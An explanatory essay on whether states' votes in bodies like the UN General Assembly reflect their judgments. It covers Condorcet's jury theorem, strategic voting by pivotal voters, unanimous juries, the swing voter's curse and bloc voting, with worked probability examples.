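# Strategic and bloc voting in international bodies: do states' votes report their judgments?

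## What the jury theorem assumes about a vote

Strategic voting means choosing a vote for its consequences, given how others are likely to vote and react. Bloc voting means a group of voters agrees on a position and votes together. Both are common in international bodies, where the voters are governments. The members of the European Union coordinate their votes at the United Nations, and so do the developing countries of the Group of 77. Governments also trade votes for aid, and some vote under threat.

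If 150 governments vote for a statement about how artificial intelligence ought to behave, that may not mean all 150 believe it. A government's judgment, as the term is used here, is what it believes to be the right answer to the question put, leaving aside anything it gains by how it votes. Whether votes report judgments matters because the best-known argument for trusting majorities assumes that they do.

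### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published that argument in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of voting for the correct one, p is above one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), the economist Duncan Black revived the result in the twentieth century and Bernard Grofman named it the "Condorcet jury theorem".

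For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum takes in every k large enough to make a majority. With three voters at p = 0.55 there are only two terms. All three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two are right with probability 0.408, so the majority is right with probability 0.575. Nine such voters reach 0.62. The United Nations has 193 member states, and for 193 voters at p = 0.55 the sum comes to about 0.92. Voters who are each barely better than a coin toss produce a majority that is right more than nine times in ten.

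The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the result by comparing the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share that are correct approaches p, the probability that any one toss is correct. Since p is above one half, a correct majority becomes almost certain.

The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. That is easy to accept when climate experts forecast a temperature and harder when governments vote on what is fair. According to the Stanford entry, jury theorems do not require moral realism (the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks), only some standard of correctness that was in place before the group started deciding. The entry describes vague questions as a bigger problem. It may be unclear whether a vote on a resolution is about what would be good for the world or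 what each state would like for itself, and a government that answers one of these questions honestly can look dishonest to someone who had the other in mind.

Even if a question has a correct answer, the jury theorem depends on three conditions. The first is that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, point out that when this probability is below one half, larger groups are more reliably wrong. If each of 193 states had a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 8 percent of the time.

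Voters must also be independent, which is more than a matter of keeping them apart. A secret ballot stops one voter from copying another, but their votes still move together if they have all read the same misleading report. In a version of the theorem that allows for such shared influences, larger groups remain more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off. The ceiling is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. So if the evidence available to everyone misleads one time in five and otherwise points the right way, neither 193 voters nor 193 million can be right more than 80 percent of the time. (Blocs do further damage, since a dozen states may then cast what is really one judgment.)

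The remaining condition, and the subject here, is that votes report beliefs. It is easy to miss because most proofs of the theorem assume it without saying so, as Austen-Smith and Banks observed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996).

Even a few states that vote without regard to their own judgment can make a correct majority much less likely. Suppose that ten of the 193 states at p = 0.55 will vote for the wrong option whatever they believe, because a powerful ally has asked them to. The other 183 must now supply all 97 of the correct votes that a majority needs, and the probability of a correct majority drops from 0.92 to about 0.73. With twenty such states, roughly a tenth of the membership, it drops to about 0.42, which is worse than tossing a coin. The twenty governments may have excellent judgment, but their votes don't reflect it. If the ally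 had favoured the right option, the probability would have been higher than 0.92, but an observer would have learned just as little about what those governments think.

### Evidence, belief and vote

Economists and political scientists who recast the theorem as a problem in game theory use three terms to describe how a vote relates to what the voter knows. A signal is the private evidence a voter has about which option is right, such as a juror's impression of a witness or a health ministry's test results. An informative vote follows the voter's signal, so others could infer the signal from the vote. A sincere vote is for the option the voter would choose if it were deciding alone, with only its own evidence.

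Some authors treat the last two as the same thing. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) defines sincere voting as voting according to one's private signal. The two often coincide, but not always, as an example adapted from *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) shows. A community is deciding whether to adopt a restrictive policy in a pandemic. Everyone wants the policy if the virus is high-risk and nobody wants it otherwise. If the risk is high, each member has a 0.9 chance of receiving a "high" signal. But the signals are biased towards "high", so the chance is still 0.6 if the risk is low.

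Now add a member who, before receiving any signal, put the probability of high risk at 30 percent. The signal comes in "high". By Bayes' rule the probability of high risk is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The member has become more worried but still thinks the risk is probably low. An informative vote would be to accept the policy, because it reports the member's evidence, and the signal was "high". A sincere vote would be to reject it, because it reports the member's conclusion. Neither vote is a lie, but the sincere one is more useful to someone who wants to know what voters think.

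Informative voting does not guarantee a good decision here either. If the risk is low, about 60 percent of the members will still see "high" signals. If all members vote informatively, a large community will then almost certainly adopt a policy that nobody would want if they knew the risk was low. Condorcet's p is only 0.4 in that case, even though each signal carries information.

A strategic vote is one the voter chooses for its consequences, given how it expects others to vote and react. It can still be sincere, since a government may weigh the consequences and find that the best vote is the one it would have cast anyway. The interesting cases are those where the strategic and sincere votes differ.

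### Two ways of voting against one's own view

A state's vote might differ from its judgment for two quite different reasons, which are easy to confuse because both are called strategic voting.

One reason a voter may vote against its own evidence is to help the group get the right answer. The Stanford entry calls this epistemic-strategic voting. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that sincere voting by everyone can fail to be rational even when all the voters want the same thing. This is because a vote affects the outcome only when the others are tied, and a tie is itself evidence about which answer is right.

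The other reason is a reward or a penalty from another government. The voting government knows what it thinks, but votes the other way to get the reward or avoid the penalty. Such inducements are called side payments. Aid is the standard example, and tariffs can also serve. A side payment depends by definition on how the state votes, regardless of whether the resolution passes.

Voting against one's evidence to help the group, unlike selling one's vote, makes sense only if the vote might be pivotal, meaning that the other votes are evenly split and this one decides the outcome. This is rare among many voters. If 192 other states are each right with probability 0.55, independently of one another, they split evenly about 2 percent of the time. A government that cares only about the outcome has to weight everything at stake in the resolution by that 2 percent chance, while a government that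 has sold its vote collects the full price whatever the margin.

The Stanford entry uses much the same arithmetic to argue that strategic voting may be less of a worry than theorists suppose. A single vote so rarely decides the outcome that even a mild desire to express one's real opinion can outweigh the strategic calculation and make sincere voting rational. This seems right for citizens in a polling booth. But the same argument applies to any effect of casting a vote that doesn't depend on the outcome, and a government's vote can also please or annoy its allies. If a government cares more about not annoying an ally than about speaking its mind, a tiny chance of being pivotal makes it less likely to vote sincerely.

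Voters who vote against their evidence for the group's sake are still aiming at the right answer, while side payments move the result towards whatever the payer wants, whether or not the payer is right. In both cases, the vote does not reflect the voter's own view.

### States as jurors

Condorcet had individual people in mind. The best-known attempt to apply his jury theorem to states is *The Law of Other States* (Posner and Sunstein, 2006), which concerns whether courts should consult the law of other jurisdictions, and in particular whether the United States Supreme Court should refer to the laws of foreign nations. Posner and Sunstein argue that the theorem gives courts a reason to do so, because if a large majority of states have made the same decision on the basis of the same belief, and the states are "well motivated", the decision is probably correct.

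Posner and Sunstein set three conditions for the jury theorem to apply to states. The states must judge on private information, be similar in the relevant ways, and decide independently rather than copy one another. On this basis, Posner and Sunstein gave qualified support to American state courts' routine practice of consulting one another's decisions, and raised some doubts about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

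The introduction to *The Law of Other States* also includes the condition that a state's practice is informative only if it reflects the judgment of the affected population or of the decision-makers. Condorcet's theorem tacitly assumes the same of votes. Suppose a country adopts a banking law because a foreign lender required it for a loan. The law is then poor evidence that anyone there thinks it wise, and it would be a mistake to count that country as one more juror in favour. The theorem provides no way to detect this mistake, so the condition has to be checked separately for each state.

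In *On Learning from Others*, a 2007 reply to critics, Posner and Sunstein wrote that if many people have independently decided that something is true, or that something is good, the theorem gives some reason to agree with them. They repeated that this holds only under certain conditions, and warned about systematic bias. Anyone who treats a vote of governments as evidence about values relies on an argument of this kind.

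Posner and Sunstein were talking about laws, though, and a law is probably better evidence of judgment than a vote in an international body. A country has to live under its own laws, whereas voting for a nonbinding resolution has few consequences at home, so a government can give its vote away for little in return. Because other governments care how it votes, the lack of legal effect doesn't necessarily leave it free to say what it really thinks.

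### How the General Assembly decides

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, regardless of its size. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, recommendations on peace and security, budgetary questions and elections to the Security Council need a two-thirds majority, while most other matters need a simple one. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, a two-thirds majority means two thirds of the members "present and voting", and the Assembly counts simple majorities the same way. States that abstain do not count as voting, so a resolution that needs a simple majority can pass by 60 votes to 40 with the other 93 states abstaining. The jury theorem, by contrast, assumes that everyone picks a side.

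Any member may ask for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. These records are the main data for research on how states vote. They also let governments see how the others voted, which a secret ballot would prevent.

The Assembly adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings. Consensus means that the text is adopted without a vote because no state formally objects. If even one of the 193 states asks for a vote, there is no consensus. A state can disagree with parts of the text and still join the consensus, as long as it finds nothing objectionable enough to force a vote.

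The guide gives a practical reason for the habit. Assembly resolutions do not legally bind members, so their effect depends on governments choosing to carry them out, and governments that voted against a text are less likely to do so. Delegates therefore spend hours negotiating over single words to find wording that every government will accept. The result is often a compromise that may not be what any one government would have written.

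Much of this work happens before a text reaches the full Assembly. Most agenda items go first to one of six Main Committees, on which all members sit. The First Committee handles disarmament, for example, and the Third handles social, humanitarian and cultural questions. A committee debates a draft, adopts it by vote or by consensus, and recommends it to the full Assembly, which then makes its own decision. A government may therefore vote twice on the same text, weeks apart, and can change its vote in between. When the Assembly acts on a draft, delegations can give an explanation of vote, a short statement of their reasons, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*. Governments use these statements, for example, to record that they supported a text but disagreed with part of it.

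## Why a rational juror may vote against its own evidence

Voters have a common interest when they would all want the same option if they knew the facts. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that even with a common interest, and without aid or threats, sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could gain by changing its strategy. If all the others vote sincerely, that voter can make a correct decision more likely by sometimes voting against its own evidence.

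### Three voters and two signals

A group must choose between options A and B. One of them is right, and before any evidence comes in, each is equally likely to be the right one. Each voter then receives one private signal, either a or b. The voters vote at the same time without discussing their signals, and the majority decides. A wrong decision is equally bad for all of them, whether the group wrongly chooses A or B.

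Suppose three voters are choosing between A and B, and each receives a signal, either a or b. If A is right, each voter receives a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. If B is right, those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Given which option is right, the voters' signals are independent. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses the same signal probabilities for a vote on pandemic policy.

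Both signals point the right way more often than not, but b is stronger evidence than a. Signal a is fairly common either way and is only 2.25 times as likely when A is right as when B is right (0.9 against 0.4), so it is mild evidence for A. Signal b is six times as likely when B is right as when A is right (0.6 against 0.1), so it is strong evidence for B.

A voter who holds an a and has nothing else to go on can apply Bayes' rule:

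P(A | a) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

A voter with signal b puts the probability of B at 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. So a voter deciding alone would follow its signal, whichever one it received. Sincere and informative voting are therefore the same here, and any failure can't be due to signals too weak to act on.

### What a tie reveals

Suppose a voter holds an a and expects the other two to vote sincerely. If the other two agree, their choice wins whatever this voter does. Its vote is pivotal only if they split, so it needs to choose well only for that case.

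The other two split when one of them holds an a and the other a b. If A is right, this happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If B is right, it happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A split is itself evidence for B, and the voter has to combine it with its own signal:

P(A | a, others split) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.48) = 0.081 / 0.177 ≈ 0.46

A voter with signal a should vote for B, although on its own evidence it puts the probability of A at 0.69. Its vote counts only if the other two are split, and then the group's three signals, including its own, are two a's and one b. The one b favors B by a factor of 6, and the two a's together favor A by a factor of only about 5.1 (2.25 × 2.25), so B is more likely to be right.

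The voter can consider what to do if the others are split without knowing that they are. Someone who buys fire insurance thinks about what would happen in a fire without believing that there will be one, because the policy pays out only if there is. In the same way, the voter can believe that A is probably right and that its own vote probably won't matter, and still see that B is the better vote if it does matter.

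Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, describe a voting rule that removes the problem and helps show its source. The group draws one ballot at random and adopts the choice on it, so the chance that a given vote is decisive no longer depends on how the others voted. Being decisive then reveals nothing about the other voters' signals, and each voter should follow its own.

The voter who switches to B helps the group. The table gives the probability of a correct decision under several ways of voting.

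| How the group decides | If A is right | If B is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter decides alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Majority rule, all three vote sincerely | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Majority rule, one always votes B, two vote sincerely | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.825 |
| Majority rule, all three always vote B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A needs all three votes, all vote sincerely | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

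If one of the three voters ignores its signal and always votes for B, the group's chance of being right rises from 0.81 to 0.825. Even this small gain shows that sincere voting by all three is not an equilibrium.

But if all three voters reason this way, B always wins and the group does no better than a coin toss. The argument for switching assumed that the other two follow their signals, because a split reveals their signals only if they do. It is also an equilibrium for all three to vote for B regardless of the evidence, because no single voter can change the result by voting differently. Laslier and Weibull point out that voting games of this kind have a great many such useless equilibria.

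A much better equilibrium is the one in which exactly one voter always votes for B. Each of the two sincere voters is then pivotal only if the other has voted for A and so holds an a. If its own signal is also a, the two signals together favour A. If its own signal is b, the pair favours B. Both should therefore vote as their signals suggest. But the model doesn't determine which of the three should ignore its signal, and the voters have no chance to arrange it. If all three have to follow the same strategy, the sensible equilibrium is for holders of b to vote for B, and for holders of a to vote for A about 98 percent of the time and for B otherwise. Han and colleagues argue in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* that real voters are unlikely to work out strategies like these, let alone all settle on the same one. That seems right, so the equilibria are better read as showing what incentives favour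 than as predicting what people do.

None of this makes the voters dishonest, since they are all still aiming at the right answer. Nor does the result show that the group is likely to err. Three sincere voters are right 81 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one voter alone, just as Condorcet would have expected. Austen-Smith and Banks left his arithmetic standing. They undermined the assumption that voters who care about the right answer will behave as the arithmetic requires, and concluded that nobody had yet given the theorem a satisfactory foundation in rational choice. (Later work went a long way towards supplying one.)

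But it makes the votes harder to learn from. In the equilibrium where one voter always chooses B, one of the three votes contains no information about the evidence, and someone reading the published result can't tell which one. That voter may well have judged that A was right.

### When sincere voting is an equilibrium

The last row of the table suggests that changing the voting rule would help. Suppose that A needs all three votes. A voter is then pivotal only if the other two have voted for A, which means that both hold a's. If it also holds an a, the group has three a's and A is right with probability 0.92. If it holds a b, the group has two a's and one b, and B is slightly more likely to be right. In both cases, the voter now does best by following its signal. The group is right about 83 percent of the time, and no other way of using three signals could do better.

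Austen-Smith and Banks proved that this is no coincidence. If all the voters have the same preferences and prior beliefs, and would each follow their own signal if deciding alone, then sincere voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule is the best one for the prior and the signals. Laslier and Weibull give the condition in a form that also covers voters who differ. Write q_A for the probability of signal a when A is right, and q_B for the probability of signal b when B is right. There are n voters and A needs k votes. Define

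R(k) = ((1 − q_B) / q_A)^k × (q_B / (1 − q_A))^(n − k)

This says how many times likelier a set of k a's and n − k b's is if B is right than if A is right. Next, let γ be the prior probability of A times the cost of wrongly choosing B, divided by the prior probability of B times the cost of wrongly choosing A. In the three-voter case γ is 1, because the options are equally likely and the mistakes equally bad. Sincere voting is an equilibrium if and only if, for every voter,

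R(k) ≤ γ ≤ R(k − 1)

The left-hand inequality means that a voter who could see all the signals would want A if exactly k of them were a's, and the right-hand one means that it would want B if only k − 1 were. The number of votes required must therefore equal the number of a's at which a fully informed voter would switch from B to A. With three voters, R(2) is about 1.19 and R(3) about 0.09, so the condition holds for k = 3 and fails for k = 2, which is majority rule.

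Voters who agree about which option is right in each case can still disagree about which mistake is worse, and then even the best voting rule may not lead them all to vote according to their evidence. Laslier and Weibull give the example of a three-member jury with two "doves", who think it equally bad to acquit a guilty defendant and to convict an innocent one, and a "hawk", who thinks the acquittal 2.05 times as bad. Each juror's signal is correct with probability 0.7 if the defendant is guilty and 0.8 if the defendant is innocent. Majority rule is best for this jury as a whole, but the condition holds only for ratios up to 2.03, so the hawk should vote to convict even with an innocent signal. If two members with intermediate views join the jury, the limit falls to 1.55 and the hawk has still more reason to do so.

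Majority rule passes the test for a group of any size if the two signals are equally accurate. A tie among the other voters then means that their signals cancel out, leaving the voter with only its own. Condorcet's original set-up has this property because every voter has the same probability p of being right, whichever option is correct. This may be why the problem went unnoticed for two centuries.

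Any difference in accuracy, however small, breaks sincere voting under majority rule once the group is large enough. Each additional pair of opposed signals multiplies the odds in favour of B by

q_B(1 − q_B) / (q_A(1 − q_A))

With the probabilities used above, this factor is 0.24 / 0.09, or about 2.7. In a group of 21, a voter who has signal a and assumes the other twenty are tied should think B about 8,000 times as likely as A. If the signals have nearly equal accuracies of 0.61 and 0.60, the factor is only 1.009, but a voter with signal a who assumes a tie should still prefer B once the group reaches 99 members, about half the size of the UN General Assembly.

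The Assembly's rules could satisfy the condition only by luck, since nobody adjusts the required majority to the evidence that governments hold on a particular resolution. With 193 voters and the same signals as in the three-voter example, the best rule would require 133 votes for A. Some questions need a two-thirds majority, which is 129 votes, only four fewer. Yet a voter who holds an a and supposes that its vote would be the 129th for A should think B more than 20,000 times as likely as A to be right.

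These cases almost never come up. If all 193 members voted sincerely under simple majority rule, they would choose correctly about 99.9 percent of the time. Sincere voting is not an equilibrium because a single member could gain by departing from it, but here the gain would be almost nothing.

There is also reason to doubt that a government should draw such extreme conclusions from a tie, because the derivation has each voter assume that all the others are following their signals. If a foreign ministry knows that it and other ministries have good evidence, and the Assembly is still evenly divided, it would more sensibly infer that many of the others were voting on instructions from a bloc or a patron than that an unusual number of b's had turned up. The tie would then be weak evidence about the merits of the resolution. The pivotal argument is strongest where voters can assume that the others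 are acting in good faith.

### Unanimous juries

The most famous application of the argument is to criminal trials. Many people defend the unanimity rule for juries as a protection for the innocent, since a single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that if jurors vote strategically, unanimity can lead to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than majority rule.

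In the model, a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the evidence comes in. Each of n jurors receives a signal of guilt or innocence, which is correct with probability p whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Every juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above q, the threshold for reasonable doubt. A single vote to acquit frees the defendant. For example, a jury might have twelve members, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9.

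Suppose a juror has an innocent signal and expects the other eleven to vote sincerely. Its vote matters only if all eleven vote to convict, which means they all hold guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the juror's own innocent signal divides them by 4. The odds of guilt are therefore 4^10 to 1, or more than a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict even though its own signal suggests that the defendant is probably innocent.

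But if every juror votes to convict regardless of its evidence, the other eleven guilty votes are no evidence of guilt. A juror whose signal points to innocence then has only that signal to go on, so it should vote to acquit. Neither sincere voting nor automatic conviction is an equilibrium.

The equilibrium lies in between and uses a mixed strategy, in which voters leave their choice partly to chance. Jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict. Jurors with innocent signals vote to convict with probability σ and to acquit otherwise. They randomize only if they are indifferent between the two votes, so the probability of guilt, given an innocent signal and eleven votes to convict, must equal q.

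If the defendant is guilty, a juror votes to convict with probability p + (1 − p)σ. If the defendant is innocent, the probability is 1 − p + pσ. Indifference requires

((p + (1 − p)σ) / (1 − p + pσ))^(n − 1) = qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

The left side is the strength of the evidence in n − 1 votes to convict, measured as a ratio of likelihoods. The right side is the strength needed to bring a juror with an innocent signal up to the threshold. Solving for σ gives

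σ = (Xp − (1 − p)) / (p − X(1 − p)), where X = ((1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp))^(1/(n − 1))

With twelve jurors, X is about 0.72 and σ is about 0.58, so a juror whose own evidence points to innocence votes to convict about 58% of the time.

The next table compares this equilibrium with sincere voting under unanimity, and with a rule under which seven votes out of twelve are enough to convict. Seven is the best threshold for these signals and this standard of doubt, so sincere voting is an equilibrium under that rule.

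| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, twelve sincere jurors | 4 in a billion | 7% |
| Unanimity, twelve strategic jurors | 0.7% | 35% |
| Seven of twelve, sincere jurors | 0.4% | 98% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors, very large jury | 0.8% | 30% |

With strategic jurors, unanimity convicts more of the innocent than the seven-vote rule does and lets about two thirds of the guilty go free.

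Strategic voting is a reasonable response to a unanimity rule that does not suit the jurors' evidence. Under that rule, sincere jurors would almost never convict an innocent person, but they would hardly ever convict anyone, since twelve correct signals in a row are rare even when the defendant is guilty. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. By that measure, strategic jurors do about a quarter less harm than sincere ones would under the same rule.

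As the last row of the table shows, adding jurors doesn't help. Under Condorcet's assumptions a larger jury would be more reliable, but in the unanimity equilibrium the chance of a wrongful conviction approaches

((1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp))^(p/(2p − 1))

which is about 0.8 percent here. If jurors were willing to convict whenever guilt was more likely than not (q = 0.5), it would approach 16 percent.

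This happens because the right side of the indifference condition, which equals 36 in this example, doesn't depend on the size of the jury. The votes of all but one juror can therefore together make guilt only 36 times as likely as it was before. As the jury grows, each vote to convict must become weaker evidence, so σ rises towards 1. In a jury of 1,000 trying an innocent defendant, about 800 jurors would receive innocent signals, but on average only about five would vote to acquit, and occasionally none would.

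*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) shows that the result also depends on how strong a single juror's evidence can be. When signals vary in strength and conviction must be unanimous, the verdict depends on the few jurors with the strongest evidence of innocence. A very large jury is then sure to be right only if such evidence can be arbitrarily strong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model limits its strength, because an innocent signal always divides the odds of guilt by four. A juror with much stronger evidence, such as having seen the defendant in another city on the night of the crime, would have no reason to defer to the other eleven.

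The model also leaves out talking, which is most of what real juries do, and it treats every failure to agree as an acquittal, though many courts would order a new trial. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium once mistrials or communication are possible, and shows that under those conditions unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. For similar reasons, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's figures don't apply to consensus adoption in the General Assembly, where delegates negotiate first and an objection only leads to a vote.

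Still, people do sometimes vote as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports on juries of three and six, some deciding by majority and others by unanimity. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict even when their own information made innocence more likely, which roughly matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions. In groups this small, though, each member had a realistic chance of casting the deciding vote.

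## When strategic voting still finds the right answer

The voters that Austen-Smith and Banks described vote insincerely only to make a correct decision more likely, so they won't necessarily decide badly. In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan built a general defence of Condorcet on this point.

### Why some equilibrium is at least as good

In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, McLennan argues that if all the voters want only the correct decision, the combination of strategies, one for each voter, that is most likely to produce it is an equilibrium. A voter could gain by changing its strategy only if the change made the group more likely to be right. No change can do this, because the combination already gives the group the highest possible probability of being right, so no voter can gain.

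The best combination of strategies must do at least as well as sincere voting by everyone. If sincere voting makes a large group almost certain to be right, some equilibrium does too. In the three-voter example, the equilibrium in which one voter always chose B did slightly better than sincere voting. McLennan proved a similar result for voters who must all follow the same strategy, though the improvement in that case can be tiny. In the same example, it is about a twentieth of a percentage point.

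The argument applies even where informative voting does badly. In the pandemic example, where "high" signals were common whatever the risk, a large community that voted informatively would adopt the policy whether the risk was high or low. But suppose members with "high" signals vote for the policy only two thirds of the time, and members with "low" signals always vote against it. The policy then gets about 60 percent of the vote if the risk is high and 40 percent if it is low, and 193 members would be right more than 99 percent of the time. That may not be an equilibrium, but by McLennan's argument some equilibrium is at least as good. The unanimity rule is an exception, because no strategy based on imperfect signals can produce a unanimous vote in one case and reliably avoid it in the other.

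McLennan showed that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will reach it rather than a useless one, such as everyone choosing B. In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han and colleagues addressed this problem by letting voters change their strategies together. Voters who are all choosing B could then agree to follow their signals instead, and would be better off. Han and colleagues count a combination of strategies as stable only if no group of voters, of any size, could gain more than a negligible amount by changing strategies together. They proved that in large groups the stable combinations are exactly those that almost always produce the decision a majority would want if it knew the facts. This holds even if some members favour one option whatever the facts, as long as neither option's committed supporters can decide the vote by themselves.

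### Large electorates

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, reached a similar conclusion for electorates whose members have different preferences as well as different evidence. In their model, everyone's preferences depend partly on the facts, but some people need much more persuading than others. As the electorate grows, the fraction of voters whose vote depends on their private evidence shrinks to zero, but the electorate still chooses as it would if all the evidence were public.

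These two findings are compatible because a small fraction of a huge electorate is still a lot of people. Suppose that 1 percent of a million voters follow their evidence, that each of them is right with probability 0.6, and that the other 990,000 are equally likely to vote either way. Those 10,000 voters give the better option an expected lead of 2,000 votes. Chance typically shifts the lead by about 1,000 votes, so the better option wins about 98 percent of the time. In an assembly of 193, though, 1 percent is about two members, too few to give the better option a reliable lead.

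This is good news about the decision, but observers can learn little from the votes because almost none of them depend on the voter's evidence. The margin is no more helpful. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that an option's vote share in equilibrium will almost certainly be very close to the share it needs to win. A narrow result would therefore reflect the voting rule and wouldn't show that the evidence was evenly balanced.

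### The swing voter's curse

Some voters do best by not voting. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) imagine a choice between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone wants the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters think there is a 90 percent chance that the cost is high.

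An uninformed voter deciding alone would keep the status quo. But if all the uninformed vote that way, any vote for the alternative must come from someone who knows that the cost is low. An uninformed voter can then change the result only when the alternative is better, and so should vote for it. If all the uninformed do this, the same reasoning favours voting for the status quo. They can avoid this problem by abstaining and letting the informed voters decide. If one of them voted anyway, that vote could change the result only by cancelling out the vote of a single informed voter, which would always be a mistake. The name "swing voter's curse" is a play on the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has overestimated what the item is worth.

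The model also allows for partisans, who support one side regardless of the facts. Enough of the uninformed then vote to offset the larger group of partisans, and the rest abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's illustration works out as follows for 1,000 members.

| Members | Number | Vote if the status quo is better | Vote if the alternative is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans of the status quo | 360 | Status quo | Status quo |
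| Partisans of the alternative | 280 | Alternative | Alternative |
| Informed independents | 36 | Status quo | Alternative |
| Uninformed independents who vote | 80 | Alternative | Alternative |
| Uninformed independents who abstain | 244 | None | None |
| Result | | Status quo wins, 396 to 360 | Alternative wins, 396 to 360 |

The 36 informed members decide the matter, as everyone without a fixed allegiance would wish. But in a large electorate, the 80 uninformed members who vote for the alternative do so whichever option they think is better, because they are only cancelling out partisans. The 244 who abstain may also have firm opinions. Someone who counted the votes as judgments would be wrong about many of these people, even though the group did well.

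McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013) replaces the sharp division between informed and uninformed voters with a continuous range of expertise. Even in a large electorate, people of moderate and sometimes below-average expertise vote rather than leave the decision to the top experts, and turnout in simple examples settles at 50 to 60 percent. This level is also best for the group, because many mediocre judges together can know more than a few experts. Forcing the abstainers to vote would make the result worse, because those who choose to vote tend to have more expertise.

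### When ties mean little

Sincere voting can also become an equilibrium again if voters are unsure about one another. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), whose paper shares its title with Damiano, Li and Suen's *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, point out that the usual model oddly assumes that voters don't know which option is right but know exactly how everyone else's vote depends on the evidence. A tie can therefore change their minds only about which option is right.

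Acharya and Meirowitz add an uncertain number of voters who don't care which option wins. If most members of a large group were following decent evidence, a tie would be almost impossible, so a voter who imagines a tie should conclude that a great many of the others are indifferent. That makes the tie much weaker evidence about the options, and the voter's own signal can matter again. This formalizes the doubt about whether a government should read much into an evenly divided Assembly. They proved that sincere voting is an equilibrium in large groups for a dense set of cases, meaning that every case where it fails has cases arbitrarily close to it where it works.

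Their result holds only if the indifferent voters' split falls within a narrow range. Take 193 members and the signals from the three-voter example, and suppose that a tie would convince a voter that four fifths of the members are indifferent. If those members vote for A about 46 percent of the time, a tie is equally likely whichever option is right, and the others should follow their signals. If they toss fair coins instead, a tie makes B about ten times as likely as A, and a voter with signal a should again vote for B. Sincere voting is an equilibrium only if the indifferent members vote for A between about 43 and 48 percent of the time, and they have no reason to prefer a rate in that range to one outside it.

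### Talking before the vote

In the models so far, voters cannot talk before they vote. If they could talk and wanted the same thing, they could pool their evidence and vote for whatever it favours. Coughlan analysed this in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* by adding a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. According to the summary of his result in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005), jurors with identical preferences report their signals honestly in the poll, and the group then decides correctly, given its evidence, under any voting rule. If jurors' preferences differ and everyone knows how they differ, no voting rule can guarantee honest reports.

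Austen-Smith and Feddersen explain why with a jury of three. Two jurors are cautious and will convict only if all three signals point to guilt. The third is willing to convict if even one does. Suppose the third juror has an innocent signal. Their report matters only if both of the others have guilty signals, since otherwise the cautious jurors will acquit anyway. But if both others have guilty signals, the third juror wants a conviction, and so reports a guilty signal. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they have no reason to believe the report.

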